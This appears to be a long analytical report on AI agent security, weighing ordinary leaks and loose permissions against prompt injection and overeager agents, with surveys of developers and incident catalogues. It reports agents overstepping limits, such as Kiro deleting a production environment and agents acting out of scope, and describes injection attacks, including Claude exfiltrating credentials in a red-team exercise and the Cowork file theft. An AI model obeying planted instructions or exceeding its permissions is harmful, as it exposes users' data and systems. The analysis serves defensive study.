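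After an incident, a company that diagnoses a fault can fix it and keep using the model, but one that suspects the model is misaligned has to doubt everything else the model has produced, including code already in service. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack and barred its own researchers from using it. A software company whose agent uploads a price list to finish a job has good reason to restrict what the agent can access but, on the evidence so far, much less reason to re-examine every line the agent has written.

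## The case for defending against ordinary leaks and loose permissions

Some practitioners expect most harm involving AI agents to come from the same failures that affect other software: somebody leaves a database open, a key leaks, an attacker tampers with a package, or an account keeps access that nobody remembers granting. A thief who already has the company's cloud key doesn't need to trick the agent or wait for the model to misbehave. Wiz, a cloud security company, argues that attention goes to "futuristic threats" while "the real dangers often come from basic risks". Wiz has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells protection against those risks, but well-documented cases support it.

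### Two open databases

In January 2025, Wiz's researchers looked at the public web addresses of DeepSeek, whose new model had just made it famous. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could query from a browser without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. A visitor could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have read other files on the server. Wiz did not try this. It alerted DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

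An online shop could have made the same mistake as DeepSeek, because nothing about it was specific to AI. Only the contents of the logs depended on DeepSeek's business. But the case matters to anyone who relies on a model provider's promises, because a provider can intend to keep them all and still leave its customers' chats open to strangers.

The second database belonged to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all of the site's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site stored its data with Supabase, a database service. A Supabase public key can safely appear in a visitor's browser if the site's owner sets rules for which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave everyone full access. The database contained login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses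 and about 4,000 private conversations, some of which included OpenAI keys. Moltbook's team needed four rounds of fixes over about three hours because Wiz kept finding more that was exposed.

A missing access rule is an old mistake, but AI played a larger part here than at DeepSeek because it wrote the faulty site and made one consequence of the fault worse. Visitors could edit posts as well as read them, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. An attacker could have used this ordinary fault to plant instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading.

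Both discoveries were exposures. They establish that anyone could have taken the data, but not that a criminal did.

### Stolen tokens and a malicious package

An attacker stole data through Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connect Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their client records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker used stolen tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would open further systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially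 affected organisations.

According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the thefts did not result from a weakness in Drift. The attacker had been in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code, between March and June, and from there reached Drift's cloud account and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. The attack didn't require sending the chat agent a message, and a simple calendar program holding the same tokens would have exposed the same customers.

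LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to models from many providers. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's understanding of how attackers published two malicious versions of it on 24 March 2026. Before each release, LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy, without requiring a specific version that someone had already checked. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and because all the build steps shared one environment, the scanner could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

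The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. The second version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that on a cluster of servers, the malware also tried to read every stored secret and install a permanent backdoor on each machine.

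Estimates of the scale differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry, so its figures probably deserve more weight. The download figures don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

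Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach tied to the LiteLLM supply chain attack. The breach may have exposed company and user data. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

The attackers could have done the same to any popular library with a carelessly secured build system. AI mattered mainly because of who uses LiteLLM. A program that works with several model providers usually holds a key for each of them, so the machine it runs on is a good target for theft.

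### How an agent enlarges an ordinary fault

A coding agent usually has no identity of its own. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) explains that it "runs as you", with whatever rights its user had when starting it. If the user still has a cloud key from a project six months ago, the agent can read it. Docker sells sandboxes for agents and so has an interest in alarming its readers, but this description matches how programs normally run on a developer's machine.

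Agents also need credentials for the services they use, and people store these carelessly. Docker cites a report by the security company GitGuardian, which found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GitGuardian also found secrets in about 3.2% of code changes made with AI assistance, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. Developers who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so AI may not have caused the whole gap.

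The third problem is unattended installation. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware after a plugin inside Cursor, an AI code editor, installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. An agent that adds one of these packages to finish a task may bring in the malware without anyone deciding to install LiteLLM.

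An attack in August 2025 used agents more directly. It began as an ordinary package compromise, in which attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. According to Docker, the malware checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If so, it used the agent to search the machine for sensitive files, with approval prompts switched off. Docker also says that in many cases an agent had installed Nx. Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data.

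The usual defences against malicious packages work for agents too. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses package versions published in, for example, the last three days. It would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, which were available for less than three hours. PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and contents of each package a project uses. LiteLLM's official container image specified exact versions in a similar way, and customers who ran it were unaffected. But a cooldown delays urgent fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them, and it doesn't protect against malware that stays hidden for a month.

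Some developers choose their agent's sandbox to guard against compromised packages. In a reply to samhita-alla's question *Are we defaulting to VM-level sandboxing before understanding the threat model?*, cpburns2009 described running a coding agent in a small virtual machine that can access only the current project folder and approved addresses. Compromised packages were cpburns2009's main worry, and the setup was "not strictly for agents". It would also hinder an overeager model or an attacker using prompt injection, but cpburns2009 didn't build it for those reasons.

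#### A deleted production environment

Permissions that are reasonable for a person can be excessive for an agent. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division asked Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. Kiro had the same operator-level access as the engineer. It deleted the tool's entire production environment to rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's mainland China regions. Docker's account of the incident draws on the *Financial Times*, which cited four people familiar with it.

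Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role", meaning wrongly set permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. This is the ordinary-security view, and it is partly right, since Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment without permission. But an engineer with the same permission would probably have asked a colleague before deleting a production system to fix a small bug. Amazon seems to have recognised this difference, because it then made peer review mandatory for production access. When a company gives an agent the same permissions as an employee, it loses the caution it was relying on when it granted those permissions to the employee.

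### Code that ran before the trust prompt

The programs around a model can have ordinary flaws. When a developer opens a new folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change. The repository contains a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before it displayed the trust prompt, so the attacker's command ran immediately. In the running example, the hook could have copied the company's cloud key before the developer saw the prompt.

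The model was not involved at that point and had not read the attacker's text, so immunity to prompt injection would not have helped. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it processes a project's settings. The company advises other builders to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet, even though the files are on the user's machine.

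Anthropic's experience with isolation software also supports this case. Its products rely on gVisor and seccomp, which limit a program's access to the operating system, and on hypervisors, which run virtual machines. All of these had years of testing against skilled attackers before anyone used them to contain agents, and Anthropic reports that they have been dependable. But the proxy Anthropic wrote itself to enforce Claude Cowork's list of approved addresses failed. Anthropic concludes that "the one you built yourself" is usually the weakest layer.

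This finding comes from one company's account of its own products, and older software has flaws too. The developer who worried about packages also mentioned attacks that break out of Docker's containers. Still, the finding gives a small team good reason to use established isolation tools and spend its limited time reviewing the code it wrote to connect them. The proxy failure is a less clear-cut example than the settings flaws, because the attack also needed a malicious file to influence the agent.

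### Access that nobody has reviewed

A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026, suggests that companies are giving AI more authority than they can supervise. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked more broadly whether they could see how AI systems access data, 84% said yes, so many of them seem confident about something they can only partly check.

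Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into separate segments, sponsored the survey, as Lagonsin (2026) notes in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. The survey's argument that companies should limit what AI can reach is also Illumio's sales pitch. But at least one result doesn't help Illumio, since only 27% said advanced AI had made segmentation more important.

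The survey found that 76% of organisations had an AI-related "issue or warning sign" in the past year, but this figure overstates how serious the problems were. The most common answer, at 35%, was that AI had recommended something that would have created a risk if followed. About a quarter said that AI had reached data it shouldn't have, and a similar share reported an unauthorised action. Like the "data leakage" answers in other surveys, these answers don't show what caused the problems.

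Sixty-nine percent of respondents took the ordinary-security view that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Some of the rest may define permissions but rely more on other controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says the reason is that it is hard to know in advance what a new agent will need. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but he says they rarely reach that point.

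Other surveys found a similar lack of review. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access, which a company needs to know before it can narrow their permissions.

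The access company Teleport tried to link permissions to harm. According to ohsem.me, 70% of the 205 security and platform leaders it interviewed said that AI had more access than a person in the same role would have. The incident rate was 76% at organisations with over-privileged AI, while 59% of all respondents reported or suspected an incident. Teleport found that the breadth of an AI's access predicted incidents better than its sophistication did. But companies that grant wide access probably also use AI for more things, which gives them more opportunities for an incident, so the result is consistent with excessive permissions causing harm but doesn't establish it.

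### Attacks in which nothing is broken

The ordinary-security view seems to have little to offer when every component works as designed and an attacker simply persuades the agent. Anthropic found an example in February 2026, when its own researchers played the attackers in an exercise. One of them emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

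The employee was allowed to use Claude Code, and Claude followed its user's instructions. Nobody had stolen a password or left a database open, and there was no bug to fix, so a team that looked only for such faults would have found nothing. Anthropic says its safeguards inside the model could find nothing anomalous in the request, and that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

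Proponents reply that the permissions were still too loose. The setup task didn't require Claude to read the credentials file or contact an arbitrary address. If the developer had blocked access to either, the attack would have failed all 25 times, however convincing the prompt. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and considers limits on file access and network connections the only defence that works in such a case. Narrowing permissions is also more manageable than trying to recognise every deceptive prompt, because defenders don't need to know how an attacker will phrase the request.

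This reply works best when the attacker wants something the agent doesn't need. Suppose the software company also has a sales agent that emails price lists to customers. The agent has to be able to read next year's prices and send them outside the company. A competitor who poses convincingly as a customer could get the list without making the agent exceed its permissions. Restricting the agent to addresses already in the customer records, or limiting it to quoting one product at a time, would reduce the loss. But neither rule would verify that a message from a listed address came from the customer.

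Investigators may also call permissions excessive only because something went wrong. After almost any theft, they can name a narrower rule that would have stopped it. If that is enough to count the theft as a permissions failure, then nearly every incident supports the ordinary-security view and none can count against it. A fairer test is whether the company could have removed the access beforehand without stopping the agent from doing its job. By that test, access to the credentials in Anthropic's exercise was clearly excessive, but the sales agent's access to the price list wasn't.

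## How developers come to hold their view of the threat

Developers seldom seem to compare the arguments for each adversary before choosing one. *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard* (Kaur, Powers and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 25 open-source developers. Almost all considered threats as they came to mind, without following a set procedure, and about half had never consciously decided to work this way.

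Some developers thought in the background about how somebody might attack their code as they wrote it. Others relied on threats they remembered, including one who didn't actively look for threats and called the process "mostly common sense". A third group began with a defence they knew, such as a secure programming language, and a few of them never worked out whether there was a threat for it to stop. Only two developers routinely used a structured method. One used STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat, and the other drew attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it.

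Developers can work well from memory when the threats are well known, as several developers of cryptographic software said theirs were. Agents are much newer, so a list remembered from older software is more likely to leave something out. A few developers had inherited a threat model along with code they copied from another project, and one of them assumed that threat model was sound. Someone who builds an agent on another company's harness could inherit an adversary model in the same way, including the assumption that the model provider can be trusted.

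Kaur and colleagues did not study agents or measure how many threats these informal habits missed. They recruited mainly from security-related projects and excluded people who never thought about threats, so the typical open-source developer is probably less systematic than their interviewees.

### What three groups of developers worried about

For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 28 independent developers in China who had each built at least one agent outside a company. They recruited most of the developers through the social platforms Rednote and WeChat, and only one had a background in security or privacy. The interviewers asked the developers what risks their own products had, how they had learned about those risks, and what they did in response.

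These developers talked a lot about wrong or harmful answers. Only one raised prompt injection without being asked, comparing it to older attacks on databases. Eight recognised that somebody might attack an agent with crafted messages. One of them described a user's comment that told an animated character it was a cat and should meow 100 times. The character started meowing. Fifteen acknowledged that data could leak, but 13 admitted sending user data to outside services or storing it unencrypted.

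Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had tried to reduce risks in an agent. Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles, such as privacy or reliability, that raised the most concern for their product. In the interview, they discussed risks related to those principles and ranked five risks drawn at random from those they considered relevant. They also mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

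Nineteen of the 35 people discussed inaccuracy, which gets worse when errors build up over a long task. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal data or intellectual property. Ten were concerned about attacks on the tools and data connected to the agent, and eight about agents violating the policies set for them. These figures count the people who discussed a risk, not those who ranked it first. The attack category also combines different parties, because it includes agents that damage a connected system by accident.

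For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers, nearly all based in Europe, about privacy in general-purpose AI systems, not agents. The interviews took place between June and August 2024, and each developer ranked five kinds of risk by urgency.

| Risk | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses, such as deepfakes | 7 | 5 | 2.72 |
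| Poor management of data | 7 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Models memorising and leaking data | 7 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended use of sensitive prompts and user metadata | 3 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Attacks that extract private data from a model | 1 | 4 | 3.28 |

The 25 developers produced 23 different orderings, about as many as would result on average if each had picked at random from the 120 possible orderings of five items. The average ranks are all close to 3, as they would be with random ordering, although Klymenko and colleagues see a clear top three. The developers had reasons for their choices, but their rankings show almost no agreement. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, is about 0.03.

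Klymenko and colleagues found that developers with similar education, experience or company size agreed little more than developers overall. This is some evidence against the idea that a developer's position determines their view, but subgroups of a sample of 25 are too small to settle the question.

The interviews are also better evidence of how developers explain their views than of how they act on them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared what engineers said in interviews with what they did in coding sessions. Engineers who described AI as a junior colleague whose work needed checking did not consistently give it instructions about security in the sessions.

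Interviewees across these studies described three influences on their priorities: failures they had seen, the people they answered to, and the fixes available to them. What their employer sells is probably a fourth, though this relies more on inference. The researchers did not follow developers over time or observe a belief changing after an event, so even the first three influences are self-reported.

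### Failures they have seen

Zhang and colleagues traced their interviewees' beliefs to social media, news about data leaks, users, friends and colleagues, former jobs and personal experience. Some also asked AI chatbots for advice. One developer described the result as "a kind of guessing plus experience". Five drew on habits or skills from corporate jobs, and one had learned in company training how to counter prompt injection. That training may have been enough to add prompt injectors to the developer's adversary model, since hardly anyone else in the group thought of them.

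Other developers had reason to worry about the model. One of Zhang's interviewees warned that an agent unable to finish its task by normal means might search local files for database credentials. At IBM, a cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give agents. One interviewee who was wary of deletion requests recalled an agent asking to delete the whole C drive. Some developers in Klymenko's study also cited a recent incident to explain why they had ranked a risk highly.

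Incidents give developers evidence about threats, but only if developers notice them. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can inspect, such as output, file changes, logs and displayed reasoning. They were much less sure how an agent makes decisions or what happens to their data, and one said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me."

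A developer might notice within minutes if the software company's agent put a wrong price on a web page, but might never discover a theft by the provider or a careful injector. Experience alone would therefore tend to make developers worry more about the model's visible mistakes than about hidden theft. This is an inference, though it fits the IBM counts. However, inaccuracy may have come first in those counts simply because wrong answers are the most common problem.

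A model provider can see failures that its customers can't. Anthropic's log of overeager actions, for example, helped shape the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode. A customer with one agent might see no such actions for months and reasonably conclude that they are rare. The provider sees many more sessions, so it can collect dozens of examples even if the customer is right.

### The people they answer to

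Independent developers answer mainly to their users. Sixteen of Zhang's 28 interviewees saw themselves as their users' peers and their work as a passion or an experiment. One excluded camera data from a product because many users would otherwise refuse to adopt it. Another, who builds agents for children, interviewed parents beforehand and learned that they worried about leaks.

Developers who listen to users can protect them, but mainly against problems that users think to mention. Few users are likely to ask whether an agent might follow an instruction hidden in a web page. This could be one reason developers who cared so much about their users rarely raised prompt injection, although their lack of security training is at least as good an explanation. Users can also make developers less concerned. Eight interviewees were indifferent to privacy, which developers attributed to their users'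 attitudes.

The IBM developers had clients, managers and regulators to satisfy. When they explained their rankings, 14 gave priority to risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 to risks that would put users off, and 12 to failures after release. Eleven mentioned legal requirements, and nine mentioned clients' concerns or current business goals. One gave a high rank to the exposure of personal data to outside tools because clients always asked about it. Another postponed work on the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because that risk came much later on the product's road map.

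Putting the product first often protects people too. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards could not tolerate invented answers, because they might cost users a lot of money. But developers who set priorities this way can rank a risk higher or lower without any new evidence about its likelihood. If a large client asks where its prompts go, the provider becomes an urgent concern, even though the provider hasn't changed.

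Responsibility also affects which risks developers consider. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers said they had limited responsibility for some risks, either because another team had built the component or the risk fell outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and called regulatory issues "not really my concern". Another depended on a tool with a security flaw that the team responsible did not consider a priority.

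Ten of the independent developers in Zhang's study passed some of the responsibility to platforms, users or others. One argued that anything on a platform's servers was the platform's problem, but also complained that platforms make developers sign terms to the contrary. Some of the open-source developers in Kaur's study left the final judgement about security to people outside the project. One hoped that "the people using my code" would decide whether it was secure enough. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that users don't understand the software well enough to find threats to it.

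In such arrangements, each side can leave a risk out of its threat model because it assumes the other side is dealing with it. Some of the developers interviewed made this assumption, but the interviews don't show how often the other side had made it too.

### The fixes within reach

Some developers in Klymenko's study gave a risk lower priority if a remedy already existed. One ranked data management last partly because "we do know how to do data governance". Five others considered poor data management important because it can cause other privacy problems. Both reasons can be true, so the developers disagreed about which one should determine the rank.

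Other reasons were just as personal. Some people considered accidental harm worse than deliberate harm. A developer who applied that view to agents would probably worry more about overeager actions than about injectors. Others paid less attention to attacks that required a skilled adversary, and still others said the right order depended on whether the system belonged to a company or on the person's role within it.

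The assumption that attacks require skill fits agents less well. In 2024, one developer gave the lowest rank to attacks that extract private data from models because "you need some skills to do that". Prompt injection can require much less skill, so a developer who still makes this assumption could easily underestimate attackers who use it.

Developers at IBM could give a risk higher priority when its remedy was poorly understood, and they gave risks with simple remedies lower priority. One developer prioritized leaks of company data because there were many unpredictable ways to make an agent reveal information, and nobody fully understood how to stop them. This can be a sensible way to plan research, but it can leave easy fixes undone. For example, a thief can use a cloud key with too much access until somebody restricts it, which may take only an hour.

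Developers also gave a risk lower priority when they trusted the component involved. Fourteen IBM developers considered how robust their model, tools and other components were. One worried less about agents inventing tool calls because the team had adopted an established method for planning actions and because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". Such trust is reasonable when test results are good, but it shouldn't extend to attacks the developer hasn't tested for. A model that always calls the right tool for an honest request might still call it for an attacker who injects instructions.

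The independent developers often trusted a provider without such evidence. Many could not run a capable model themselves, and one considered it "inevitable" that they would send private information to a remote provider. Twenty-one of the 28 rarely read formal documents, such as privacy policies, before using an outside service. One explained that they would need the service whatever the document contained. Six had not added protections of their own because they assumed reputable services were secure by default.

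Yet 13 of the 28 described the platforms as opaque, and one compared them to "a black box", so their trust seems to have come more from a lack of alternatives than from knowledge of what providers do. Price and reputation also mattered. One developer looked at price first, then preferred large companies, especially those that promised not to read users' data again.

Practitioners with more choice can be more suspicious of vendors. One of Salerno's interviewees felt more comfortable when models ran on the company's own infrastructure, and another considered where code was sent and whether it might become training data. Even so, 57% of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions were more likely to grant one if they trusted the tool or its vendor. A good reputation may be some evidence of how a vendor behaves, but much weaker evidence of whether its agent will obey a planted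 instruction.

It makes sense for developers to spend little time on a risk they can't reduce, but it's a mistake to conclude that the risk is small. The software company in the running example may have no practical alternative to its provider, but it can still decide which repositories the agent may open. A developer who has stopped thinking of the provider as a possible adversary might never consider which ones to allow.

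### What their employers sell

Commercial pressure clearly affected what the IBM developers did about risks. Twelve said that reducing risk conflicted with keeping the agent useful, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes. Ten said that reducing risk competed with other business priorities, and 22 mentioned engineering costs. It is less clear that the pressure changed their beliefs. They could describe the risks they had put off addressing, so at least some were still aware of the danger.

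A company that sells security, by contrast, benefits when customers worry, especially about threats its product can stop. *A tale of two cybers* (2020) found that commercial interests bias which threats security firms report publicly. The study covers 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Few of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society groups, which often can't afford expensive protection. Those that did concentrated on well-known victims and attackers.

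According to *A tale of two cybers*, firms' public reports on hacking serve mainly as advertising for their paid services, so the firms favour unusual techniques and prominent victims. Even if every report were accurate, a reader who learned about hacking only from these reports would have a distorted idea of who gets attacked.

The study predates today's agents and did not measure what developers believe, so applying it here requires an inference about how such reports reach them. Some of the developers Zhang studied learned about risks from the news, and much of the research in that news comes from security companies. If these companies choose which agent incidents to report in the same way, developers will hear more about ingenious attacks on famous companies than about forgotten keys at small ones.

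Okta, Wiz and Microsoft all sell products that address the dangers they emphasise, but self-interest is only one possible explanation. A company that scans cloud systems will find open databases because that is where it looks, and its employees may sincerely conclude that open databases are the main problem. The belief may also come first, and lead someone who considers permissions the greatest danger to found or join a company that manages them. None of these studies compared people in similar jobs at companies that sell different products, which would help to separate these explanations.

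Employers' interests also don't predict every view. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports of incidents that embarrassed them, although openness may help their reputations. And a claim that helps a company sell its product can still be true. For example, O'Reilly's survey supported Okta's emphasis on excessive permissions.

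## Whether incident records show which party does the most harm

Incident counts don't reliably show which party does the most harm, because an incident can have several causes and the count depends on which one the investigator records. The file theft through Claude Cowork is an example.

The security company PromptArmor published the attack in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. In the demonstration, a planted file led Claude to upload the user's other files, and Cowork's network filter let them through because Anthropic's domain was on the approved list. According to Anthropic, the planted file also contained the attacker's API key, which directed the upload to the attacker's Anthropic account. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* adds that the stolen document contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

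| Link in the chain | Party that gets the blame | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The planted file | Injector | Without it, Claude would have had no reason to upload anything |
| Claude's compliance | Model | A model that ignored the text would have left the files alone |
| The network filter | Nobody in particular (an ordinary fault) | It checked where the files were going but not whose account would receive them |
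| Anthropic's file service | Model provider | It accepted the files and made them available to the attacker |

Writers on the case emphasised different causes. Willison filed it under prompt injection and the lethal trifecta. Anthropic named its own filter as "the piece that failed". PromptArmor, in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, blamed "known-but-unresolved isolation flaws" in Claude's environment. Someone who distrusts the model could add that although the main demonstration used Claude Haiku, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

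The case that Anthropic, the provider, acted as an adversary is the weakest of the four, because its service only did what the holder of a valid key asked. A stronger case against Anthropic is that it released a product with a flaw it already knew about.

Removing any of the four links would have stopped this theft, so anyone recording one cause per incident would have to choose among them arbitrarily. If a record instead assigned each link the harm that removing it would have prevented, each would get 100%, and the totals would include the same theft four times. A register of actual losses might omit it because it was a researchers' demonstration.

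### What the surveys count

Surveys usually ask whether something went wrong, not who caused it. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey of 445 IT and security professionals conducted in September and November 2025. Fifty-three percent said agents at their organisation had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents to an Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) survey for Cequence Security said an agent had acted outside its intended scope.

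These answers could describe an agent that followed injected instructions, an overeager agent, or an agent whose administrator had given it the wrong access. According to TechInformed, EMA's wording was "outside its intended scope or authorized access", which combines two problems. For example, an agent that uses a valid key to delete the wrong folder has acted outside its intended scope but within its authorised access.

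The 65% also includes near misses. Twenty-nine percent of EMA's respondents reported a measurable impact on their organisation, and about 36% had caught the problem before it did material harm. Both surveys count organisations rather than events, so a company that had one mistake counts as much as a company that has a problem every day. Some of EMA's respondents worked at companies that were only evaluating agents, according to Cequence.

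Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire. Only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceeded their permissions, and Zenity's chief executive concluded that violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". But only 53% reported a violation. Many of the remaining 39% may not have known, since only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. Among EMA's respondents, 47% had no reliable list of their agents, and about 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days. Respondents with these gaps can't reliably report how often their agents misbehave, let alone why.

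### Two catalogues with opposite answers

Researchers who collect individual incidents do assign causes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept the 199 in which they could confirm the event and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

| Type of incident | Total | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
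|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in real use | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstrations on released products | 89 | 88 | 76 |

Planted instructions are the most common cause across all 199 incidents, accounting for 82, but they caused almost none of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody in real use. The most common causes of those 72 were actions on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient (23), and high-impact actions that a human process would have checked first (21). In another ten, the agent pursued its goal beyond its scope. People who defend against injectors and people who defend against the model could therefore both cite this catalogue.

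The counts also depend on the rules for assigning causes. When a report names several causes, Wang, Alam and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes a production database because it mistakes it for a test copy, they record a wrong target, even if the agent should never have had access to it. They use "unchecked authority", their nearest category to excessive permissions, only when no other cause fits. This makes the model's mistakes more prominent than the permissions that made them harmful. Yet they recommend tighter permissions for both leading causes, so a defender who blames permissions could count 44 of the 72 incidents as support. When another AI model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55.

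*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a larger catalogue, which lists 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. It includes cases in which the AI system was only the target or a person acted on its output, so the best comparison is with the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 involved real harm: 44 were attacks, 34 were failures with no adversary, and three came from researchers' work. Attacks are therefore the largest group of harmful cases in this catalogue, whereas Wang, Alam and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 cases.

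Different rules for what to count probably explain much of this reversal. Wang, Alam and colleagues put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group and exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, while Kumar and colleagues include misuse as a category. The Kumar collection also ended before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many of their cases in the autumn. Timing makes a large difference because, in the catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues, incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. About four out of five of the 2025 incidents had an attacker.

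Neither catalogue is very useful for testing the case for defending against excessive permissions. Kumar and colleagues include a field for the agent's access to tools, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 of those records, their sources also lack information on what the safeguards did.

General databases of AI incidents are larger but less useful for this question. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and contributors can classify technical causes with an optional scheme. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a second public collection, AIAAIC. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 in one database and 16 in the other, only six appeared in both. The final 695 cases range from chatbots to a fatal Tesla crash,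 and Wang, Xiao and colleagues sorted them by how the interaction between person and system failed, not by who was responsible.

### What breach reports add

Reports on data breaches cover many more cases and have separated causes for longer. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025. It records the actor, the action, the affected asset and the type of damage separately, so one breach can count towards several findings. For example, people played a part in 62% of breaches, and third parties such as suppliers in 48%.

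This method suits the Cowork attack better than a single label does, but its categories predate agents. Actors are typically outsiders or employees, and actions include hacking, misuse and error. An agent that uploads a price list unprompted doesn't fit easily into any of these. In Verizon's data on policy violations, employees' use of unapproved AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action, and source code was what they submitted most often. The data cover what employees sent to model providers but not what the providers did with it.

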